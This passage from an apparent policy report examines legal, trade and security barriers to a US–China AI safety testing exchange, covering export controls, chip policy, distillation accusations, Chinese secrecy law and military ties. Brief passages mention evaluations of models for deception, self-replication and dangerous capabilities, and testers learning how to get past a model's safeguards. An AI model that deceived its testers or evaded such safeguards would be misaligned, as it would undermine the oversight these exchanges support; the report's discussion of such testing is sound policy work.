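The order's legal basis is less clear than its effect. An export ordinarily means sending an item abroad or revealing technology or source code to a foreigner. That definition does not obviously cover using a model over the internet, because the user receives answers while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic complied,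 so no court had to decide whether Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The order's breadth matters more for a testing exchange than its length. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet by Anthropic's account, the order made no exception for allied testers. If Commerce can cut off British government testers on a Friday evening, no American official can promise Chinese testers that they will keep access to a closed model until they finish.

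In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a separate rule requiring a licence to export the parameters of certain advanced closed models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The rule therefore remained formally in effect, and a later commerce secretary could tell officials to enforce it.

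### Chips from the H20 to Shenzhen

The legal rules have changed slowly, but chip policy has reversed several times since Trump returned to office. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The requirement amounted to a ban. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

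On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the sales revenue going to the US government. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule replacing its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

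Washington then tightened its policy again shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, with what CNA called "fresh US curbs on AI chips".

These reversals took place alongside a wider trade truce, which Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea in October 2025. China suspended new controls on rare earths. In exchange, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026, and the tariff truce and China's rare-earth suspension were due to end a day later (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The truce is now due to expire in January 2027.

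### The Nvidia affair and the chip bills

A scandal at Nvidia has made it harder for the administration to offer China concessions on chips. On 5 November 2026 three Republican committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to brief them on his dealings with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. They called her a "publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). Beijing denied that she was a spy (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). Huang resigned on 12 November.

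Nvidia's board reinstated the executive on 23 November, apparently after Trump joined its meeting to argue for his return. The next day, senior Democrats on four House committees demanded to know when Trump had first learned of the allegation (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *House Democrats Demand Answers from Trump on NVIDIA*, 2026). Trump at first denied that anyone had told him in May about the security risks, then said they "could have been mentioned". The allegation remains unproven, but it has given both parties a reason to investigate how the administration handles technology sales to China.

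The chairmen used the affair to press Congress to add four bills to the annual defence act (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. The MATCH Act would push allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology over the internet, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres.

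Only the last of these clearly bears on testing. If its final wording covered AI models as well as chips, Commerce would have a firmer legal basis for orders like the one it sent Anthropic, and Chinese testers would need permission to query an American model remotely. The other three would affect an exchange indirectly by giving Beijing another grievance.

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, expects the affair to create momentum for export control laws, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia, and National Security* (2026). In a television discussion recorded on 3 December, he agreed that enforcing such laws would still depend on the president. The administration, for example, decided not to enforce the 2025 rule on model parameters.

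### Why chips stayed out of the AI talks

When American and Chinese negotiators met in New York in September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else. Washington probably excluded them for two reasons. Doing so denied an argument to critics such as Harding at the Heritage Foundation, who were ready to attack any deal that exchanged chips for Chinese promises on safety. Linking chip controls to AI safety would also have rewarded China for appearing not to care about AI risks, since it could then have demanded concessions for measures it needed for its own security.

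China accepted the arrangement, at least for the September agreement. It gained a channel for warnings and recognition as one of two leading AI powers, and it could still bring up chips in the trade talks. The separation has also held under some pressure. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new curbs, and American officials said beforehand that Trump did not plan to bring up Nvidia with Xi.

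But the two sets of talks are separate mostly in their agendas, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead both and will probably still have a chip dispute in mind when they discuss AI safety. China has also used talks on shared dangers to protest about other matters. It suspended climate talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. The new chip curbs came in the same month as the AI round that has no public record. That may be a coincidence, but Beijing would lose almost nothing by postponing a testing meeting.

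Export controls and safety testing also overlap technically. Supporters of chip controls could cite a safety-testing finding, such as CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, as evidence that the controls work. A Chinese team might prompt tighter controls if it showed that its best model was stronger than Americans believed, and it would confirm that existing controls hurt if it revealed how few chips it had. Chinese teams would therefore have a reason to say little about how capable their models were or what hardware they ran on.

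The separation could probably hold for an exchange of published methods, which neither side can easily turn into a concession. It is less likely to hold for model access, since Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should open their systems to a government that denies them chips. The truce's expiry in January will be an early test. Either government could easily cancel a planned meeting of testers if the negotiations went badly.

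### Accusations of copying by distillation

American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

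Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, account details and patterns of use. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within a day. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to switch together so quickly. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and holds the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The figures also don't measure how much the copying improved the Chinese models.

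When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in September 2025, the company said it had not trained R1 by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained text written by other AI systems. That would explain why a model sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, but it does not address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials have rejected the wider charge of theft. Defenders of the companies also note that distillation is a common technique and that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing.

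MacCarthy observes that US officials "accepted and amplified" the companies' reports of theft, and that the State Department told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. This would make it harder for an official to justify giving Chinese testers access to a closed American model.

Supervised testing would add little to what a determined company could obtain anyway. A test with 500 questions and 20 attempts at each would produce 10,000 exchanges, less than 0.1 per cent of the number Anthropic alleged. MacCarthy also notes that many Chinese researchers already use American models through foreign intermediaries, although American companies officially refuse Chinese users.

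That defence is weaker for an unreleased model, which nobody can yet reach through an intermediary, and for one with its safeguards switched off. Records of such a model planning an attack would be far more useful than the same number of ordinary answers. The developer could withhold those records by running the tests itself and giving the Chinese team only the scores. But the Chinese team would then have to trust the developer to run the tests honestly, which access is mainly meant to avoid.

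### How long the controls would last

The basic export rules are durable. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, and presidents of both parties have used them. BIS can amend the rules without advance notice or public comment, so a willing administration could create an exemption for safety testing within weeks. If nobody acts, the rules and their exceptions for published material and fundamental research remain, so American testers can count on being allowed to share public methods under the next president too.

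Commerce's power to cut off a particular model is also likely to outlast Trump unless a court or Congress limits it. Each use of the power depends on circumstances, as the 18-day order against Anthropic showed, which makes it harder for testers to plan around than a fixed ban.

The export-control listings of BAAI and Z.ai are durable in practice, although officials who answer to the president could remove them. A Democratic administration listed one and a Republican administration listed the other, neither listing expires, and any of four departments can block removal. Testers can work around the listings by choosing unlisted Chinese partners or meeting to draft a public standard, which is easier than getting the listings removed.

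The bargaining over chips is the least durable of these constraints. Its terms have changed several times in under two years and could change again in January. A future president could allow China to buy more chips or none, and could keep chip sales separate from AI safety or openly link the two. The temptation to link them will remain as long as China wants chips that the United States controls. It would weaken if Chinese companies learned to make good enough chips themselves, but Washington would then have less to offer in any negotiation, including one about testing.

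## Why Beijing limits what foreigners may see

Chinese law can stop a laboratory from giving American testers a model, much as American export rules can stop CAISI from sending one to Beijing. But the law already allows a Chinese laboratory to share some of its work, and officials could approve much of the rest. Their decision depends on what they think Washington wants from the talks, and many Chinese writers think it wants to hold China back.

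### What the secrecy laws cover

Four sets of rules could apply to a laboratory that shared its tests or models with foreigners.

| Rules | What they could cover | Who decides | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Classified test results; unclassified "work secrets" of state bodies | Government bodies classify; the secrecy authorities settle doubtful cases | Under the criminal code, usually 5 to 10 years in prison for illegally giving secrets to foreigners, with life or death sentences possible in the gravest cases |
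| Data Security Law, in force since 2021 | Training data or test records that count as "important" or "core" data | Ministries and regions list important data; the Cyberspace Administration reviews exports of it | Fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and closure of the business |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023 | Documents and data "related to national security and interests" | The Ministry of State Security and its local offices | Up to 15 days' detention and a fine for minor cases; prison under the criminal code for others |
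| Technology export rules | Unpublished models, source code and some testing tools | The commerce and science ministries | Fines, loss of trading rights and, in serious cases, criminal charges |

The State Secrets Law is very broad. The subjects that can be secret include science and technology, economic and social development, and anything else the secrecy authorities choose. The 2024 revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked.

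Suppose staff at the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory found that an unreleased Chinese model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and they wanted to warn CAISI. If a ministry had classified the work, they would need official approval, which the law allows for in foreign cooperation. Even if nobody had classified it, they could still face prosecution, because the criminal code also punishes illegally giving foreigners "intelligence". In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted that word to include matters of national security and interest that are not yet public. The secrecy authorities can assess the information after an investigation has begun, so a researcher might learn only then that the warning was a crime.

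The Data Security Law is somewhat more predictable. Since March 2024, organisations have had to submit data for an export review as "important" only if the authorities have told them it is important or have published that decision. A list of test scores would rarely qualify. But the law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval. CAISI is neither, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls, so a cautious lawyer in China would probably ask for approval anyway.

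The clearest ban on sharing results concerns hacking tests. Under rules in force since September 2021, people who find an unpublished software flaw may not tell any foreign organisation about it except the product's maker. If a Chinese model found a new flaw in Google's browser during a test, the testers could tell Google but not CAISI. They could still tell CAISI how many flaws the model had found, unless that number was also considered sensitive.

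### The October 2026 export list

China sorts technology into three groups for export. According to a ministry explanation translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export prohibited technology, need a licence to export restricted technology and must register their contracts for the rest. The list in force since July 2025 is the Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Other laws and regulations, not the catalogue, cover how officials review applications.

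On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Xi's state visit to Washington, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *South Reviews*, describes the proposed thresholds. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", of high-performance agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure, and of AI technology for generating malicious code.

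The exemptions matter more for testing than the thresholds. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software query a model on the developer's servers. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers that release open models in future would get automatic licences.

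ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the Chinese company Baidu, has more than two trillion parameters. Under the draft, American testers could question it through an API, but Baidu would need a licence to give them a copy. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are just as large but would be exempt. The draft closely resembles the American rule of January 2025, which Trump's officials decided not to enforce. Both use the same training threshold and exempt open models. The draft allows more remote access than the order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June.

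Some tests could need a licence. The draft restricts AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws, and many hacking tests include such methods. A full record of a model writing malware might fall under the prohibition on malicious code. Some biology tests could also be affected, because the additions include some technology for handling pathogens.

The "top ten" condition could also discourage developers from taking part in joint tests. A company may not know where its model ranks until someone compares it with others, so a high score could bring the model under the licensing rules. It is also unclear whose ranking would count.

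Chinese officials give both safety and commercial reasons for the draft. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministries called the controls "necessary" and cited the misuse and abuse of technology. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) that the list would help stop others from "cherry-picking" China's best technology. He added that the United States, the European Union and Japan also manage technology exports. 荣 says another purpose is to give China a bargaining chip and a bottom line in talks on AI governance. If so, Beijing might relax the list for a good enough offer.

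Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the ministries published it.

### Limits on AI staff

Even a laboratory with permission to share its work may be unable to send anyone to explain it. By May 2026 the authorities had reportedly told leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. In late September some founders and executives learned that their spouses and children needed approval as well, according to 정 (2026), *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, a South Korean article based on Bloomberg's reporting. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, university researchers and managers of state companies before extending them to people at private businesses.

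A published rule that took effect on 15 September lets the authorities stop people from leaving the country on suspicion of endangering "industrial or technological security" by breaking the rules on exports or technology sales. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the rule from the state-run *China Daily*. *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (Pandey, 2026) reported that analysts worried about how much the rule could cover. An engineer who described an unpublished testing method at a meeting in Geneva could have trouble travelling again if an official later decided that the method needed a licence.

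The travel limits seem to stem more from fear of losing staff to Western companies than from fear of safety talks, so officials could exempt a small delegation without giving up the policy's main purpose. Meetings in China would be easier for the Chinese side, as Hecker found with his unofficial nuclear meetings after 2013, but not for the Americans. In July 2025 the State Department confirmed that China had barred an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving the country. That office, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department.

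China has also restricted the sale of AI companies to foreigners. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. According to 荣, Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the sale, and in August Manus declared itself independent again. The case showed other founders that moving to Singapore would not put their technology beyond Beijing's reach.

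### American models in China

China has not approved any American models for public use, but according to MacCarthy, the authorities implicitly tolerated researchers who used them through foreign intermediaries.

Chinese authorities became less tolerant of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in July 2026. China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned that some versions contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic. It told users to remove the tool or upgrade to a version without that code, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). MacCarthy interpreted the warning as an instruction to avoid Anthropic's models and the start of a wider crackdown, but the notice was not a ban, since it gave users the option to upgrade. Alibaba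 went further and prohibited its employees from using the tool.

Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*). That reply answers a complaint about customers' rights better than one about what the software sent back. But a company that wants to block Chinese users has a reason to find out where its users are, so both sides may have been describing the same code.

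The dispute resembles CAISI's instructions to look for backdoors in Chinese AI. Each government now warns its citizens that the other country's models may spy on them. An American team that offered Chinese testers testing software would probably have to let them read all the code first, and the Americans would want the same in return.

### What Chinese writers suspect

Many Chinese commentators doubt that Washington's concern about safety is sincere, though not all of them reject the talks. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted in July that the September talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses". He thought Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections and would return to containing China afterwards. He also accused Washington of promoting global rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage, Asia Times (2026) reported.

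Part of his prediction came true. The September agreement contained few specific promises, and Washington announced new chip restrictions in November. But Bessent proposed exchanging testing practices a week after the elections, when the offer could no longer win Republicans any votes. That is hard to explain if the talks were only a campaign tactic.

Suspicion about rules has a firmer basis in what American officials have said. In an interview around the time of the May summit, Bessent said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Fudan University paper by three of its researchers, concludes from his remarks that he wanted to embed American values in global norms. In November he again used "best practices" to describe what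 he expected the two countries to exchange. Americans probably hear a modest technical offer in that phrase, but a Chinese official who remembers the May interview could reasonably hear a plan to make American tests the world's standard, which is one of CAISI's official tasks.

Another article from the same centre warns that Washington seems to be building a global licensing system, under which other countries might need White House approval to train their own frontier models (Fudan University). The 18-day order against Anthropic's models gave foreigners a good reason to worry about depending on American permission, although American officials would say they are selling AI technology to willing buyers.

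Chips are the third grievance. The Fudan researchers call them the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. By that standard Washington did badly in November, and it had already kept chips out of the AI talks. The argument has some force, since a country that believed AI threatened everyone might be expected to offer something in return for help. But the American safety concern could still be sincere, because a government can fear both a dangerous model and a stronger rival, and might see chip controls as a sensible answer to both.

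Washington's treatment of Chinese companies adds to the suspicion. In July, while the two governments were preparing to talk, American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI developers over claims that Moonshot AI had built Kimi K3 by distilling American models. Beijing's reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), flatly denied the charge but also argued that distillation was common in both countries. The two points are in tension, but they show why officials in Beijing might be suspicious of an American request to examine how a Chinese model behaves.

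Chinese officials also fear that testing would help American spies. A US rule in January required shipments of H200 chips to pass through the United States for testing, and the Fudan researchers report that this heightened Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security publicly accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. The NSA's director decides which American models count as dangerously capable of hacking. A Chinese tester who told CAISI how to get past a model's safeguards would have to assume that the NSA might learn of it, and Chinese banks or power companies could be using the same model.

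That fear is reasonable when it concerns an unfixed weakness in a closed Chinese model. It is much less reasonable for an open model, because the NSA can download DeepSeek's models and look for weaknesses without permission.

### The argument for access

Chen lists access to technology among the issues that China "truly cares about". In testing, the argument for access is that nobody can properly assess a model they cannot use, because a developer's reported score does not show how hard the testers tried.

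CAISI repeats some of the tests that Chinese developers report, and it would be unlikely to accept a Chinese company's claim that a closed model was safe without testing it. Chinese testers could ask for the same access to American models. As long as the strongest American models stay closed to them, they would have to take much more on trust than the Americans would when the two sides discuss results.

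In Washington, the same request sounds like an attempt to obtain American technology. On 21 July, the day Reuters first reported the planned talks, Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones, and that it did not condone intellectual property theft. After such statements, few officials would want to defend an exception for Chinese testers.

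Both interpretations may be correct, because the same access could help both an honest tester and someone trying to copy the model. China could make its case more persuasive by offering access to its own unreleased models first, but it has been moving in the other direction. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies in July to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The API exemption in the October draft might still allow a trial in which American testers query an unreleased Chinese model on its developer's servers without receiving a copy.

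### What China has made public

Despite its secrecy laws, China has published a good deal about AI risks. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 tells organisations to grade a risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework shows American officials which dangers Chinese regulators take seriously. But it is guidance, not law, and sets no test scores above which a developer must hold a model back.

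The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is closer to what testers need. It divides results into three zones. A developer may release a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, needs stronger safeguards for a yellow-zone model, and should suspend development or release of a red-zone model. In July 2025 the laboratory published results for recent models in seven areas, including hacking, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had reached the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

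That is a fairly sensitive finding for a state-backed laboratory to publish, which makes it hard to argue that Chinese secrecy law prevents all sharing of results. But the laboratory chose what to release and could consult officials first. Its staff would take a greater risk by answering an American tester's unexpected question in person.

Outsiders can learn far more from open-weight models than from either framework. DeepSeek has published the full parameters of V4 Pro under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them, so outsiders can check the company's claims, as CAISI did. Chinese developers release models this way mainly to win users, and the benefit to safety testers is a side effect.

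Unofficial research exchanges have also continued. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019. They published a joint glossary of AI terms in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. China Focus says these exchanges have survived partly because they are privately funded, so neither government had to approve a budget for them. But it adds that their work rarely reaches American policymakers, and that Western researchers sometimes wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the state's.

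Xi has repeatedly asked for official talks as well. During his September visit he told Trump that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more, and he called for joint efforts against the misuse of AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, but in China they have practical value. Kyle Chan of Brookings called the official dialogue a "green light from the top" for others to take part. A laboratory director who wanted to meet CAISI could quote Xi in the application.

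The Fudan researchers are suspicious of American rules but also want such talks. They argue that both countries have a security interest in keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and that Bessent's focus on those groups is acceptable to both sides because it avoids the military rivalry. If so, Chinese testers would find it easier to study misuse by such groups than to assess either country's own abilities.

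### Why Beijing prefers the United Nations

China would rather have the main rules for AI made at the United Nations than in an agreement with Washington. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, and Xi promoted the idea at that autumn's APEC summit. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, Asia Times reported.

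Beijing prefers the UN to bilateral talks partly because every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and many developing countries want cheap technology and training more than they want limits on frontier models. China can offer them open models, whereas in a bilateral meeting it faces American complaints about theft. Working through the UN also gives Beijing a principled way to answer the fear that Washington will write the rules alone. A Shanghai organisation would serve these aims too, with the added advantage that China would have helped to design it.

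Washington has rejected this approach. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed "centralized control and global governance" of AI. American testers could therefore hardly join even a technical exchange run by the new organisation.

The preference need not block a bilateral exchange, since China joined the SI Dialogue while promoting its own organisation, but it does affect how Beijing would want to present one. Chinese officials could more easily defend a common test that other countries could also use than one that CAISI wrote and China adopted. Drafting the test as a public technical standard would suit them, and American export rules already make some allowance for such work.

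### How quickly Beijing changes course

Chinese secrecy can look fixed next to American AI policy, which has changed often since 2025. The statutes support that impression. China passed the State Secrets Law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and 2024. The law has no expiry date, and the latest revision extended officials' duties. China also broadened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023.

What officials allow under these laws changes much faster. For years Chinese authorities encouraged developers to publish their models, but they spent part of 2026 considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the best ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* relayed a Financial Times report that regulators had consulted AI companies about limits on downloads. Companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and drive away users abroad, according to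 TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. In July MacCarthy thought China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. The October draft instead offered automatic licences for open releases. Beijing had moved away from the stricter option within about three months, possibly because of the companies' warnings.

Trade controls can change overnight, but when Beijing eased its own in 2025, it still refused to supply the American armed forces. In December 2024 China had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other materials that have military uses. On 9 November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed their trade truce, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), a one-sentence notice, suspended that ban with immediate effect until 27 November 2026. The notice left in place the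 part of the 2024 measure that prohibits exports of dual-use goods to American military users.

Beijing has closed access quickly. The authorities did not publicly object when Manus moved to Singapore, but they began investigating the company's later sale within two weeks. They also extended the travel limits on private-sector AI staff to their families within about four months.

China and the United States both have lasting laws that give officials wide discretion, and officials in both countries use it differently from one month to the next, so the contrast between a steady China and an erratic America is mostly wrong. The Chinese changes are harder to follow. Trump's orders are published and companies can publicise a letter from the Commerce Department, but Chinese executives reportedly learned of the family travel rule privately, and the public learned of it from Bloomberg.

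A general statement that Beijing supports cooperation would do little to protect Chinese testers if policy suddenly changed. They would need written approval naming the meeting, the material they could share and the official responsible. Published models are a safer basis for cooperation, because Beijing cannot recall the copies of DeepSeek's V4 Pro that people around the world have already downloaded.

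## How each side reads the other's military ties

Even if Beijing approved a testing exchange and American export rules allowed it, officials in either country could refuse for fear that the other side's testers would pass what they learned to the military. Americans usually attribute this fear to military–civil fusion, China's policy of moving technology and resources between civilian bodies and the armed forces. Chinese writers make a similar complaint about American laboratories, which sell their models to the Pentagon and let security agencies test them.

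### Fusion as a policy and as a label

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced it under its present name in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. He wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to draw on commercial technology, and he wants private companies to compete for contracts that state-owned arms makers used to dominate. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their aims for the defence industry have stayed the same.

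Washington uses the term "military-civil fusion" more loosely. In May 2020 Trump ordered officials to refuse visas to some Chinese students and researchers, in an order that defined fusion as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, argues that this definition describes technology transfer in general. The Chinese policy is mostly about barriers between China's army and its own companies. A companion article in Defense One (2021) gives the example of the video app TikTok, which the first Trump administration tried to ban partly as an "active" participant in fusion. The administration "could produce scant evidence" that the app had harmed national security.

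An American official who defines military ties narrowly can ask whether a particular Chinese laboratory has sold anything to the PLA, but under a loose definition the laboratory has no way to show that it has no such ties.

### How far fusion reaches AI developers

The best public evidence comes from PLA contracts. McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They examined the 338 organisations that won at least two. Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership, which together won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions.

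Their contracts averaged only about $170,000, however, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms. Eleven of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned firms or research bodies with long-standing defence ties. The private companies near the top of the list included iFlytek Digital, which works on speech recognition, and PIESAT, which processes satellite data. CAISI has not evaluated models from either company.

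The study covers only published notices, so a laboratory missing from the data may still do military work. Because the study starts from organisations that won contracts, it can show that many of the PLA's AI suppliers are private, but not what share of China's private AI companies supply the PLA.

Other counts are harder to interpret. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), partly produced by Strider, a company that sells security intelligence, found that 88 of the 856 organisations building China's AI data centres had ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. The last category is broad. BAAI is on the Entity List, so a builder might be counted because of a purely civilian project with BAAI.

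The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA's intelligence staff very likely use models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Military use of a model is therefore poor evidence that its developer works for the military.

The PLA also sends people out to find commercial technology. Its science and technology commission set up a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen, a centre of the technology industry. CNAS compares the group to the Pentagon's office for buying from start-ups. An army that could take what it wanted would have less need to court companies in this way. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* likewise describes subsidies and tax breaks for civilian companies that adapt their products for military use. CNAS found that companies have no legal duty to take part in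 fusion, but it accepted that the Chinese state does not need a law to make a company hand over technology.

CNAS argued in 2021 that Americans overstated the reach of military-civil fusion, since only a limited share of China's technology companies openly supported the military and many found defence contracts slow and unprofitable. That argument has weakened somewhat. In the CSET data, private companies won 61 per cent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned firms, although each notice lists only the three best bids. Lee, an American major, concludes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (2025) that the policy has sped up the PLA's modernisation.

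CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many of their authors worried the PLA was still behind the US military in using AI.

This evidence doesn't support treating every Chinese laboratory as part of the military, but a general rule is much easier to apply than a case-by-case check. CSET's *China is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes Bresnick as seeing "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

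### American laboratories seen from China

Chinese defence scholars also apply the term "military–civil fusion" to the American system, and according to CNAS they think the United States has achieved more of it than any other country. They have plenty of evidence to cite. For example, American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking.

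By February 2026, Anthropic was the only one of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways*. The Pentagon has also cleared Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, for classified work.

American developers restrict Chinese access on security grounds as well. Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its models in September 2025, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

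*Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation* (Yao and Li, 2026), a Fudan University commentary, describes Claude as the first commercial language model to enter classified US military networks. China Daily relayed Western reports that American forces had used Claude in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In March 2026, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" (Citizen Digital, *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*).

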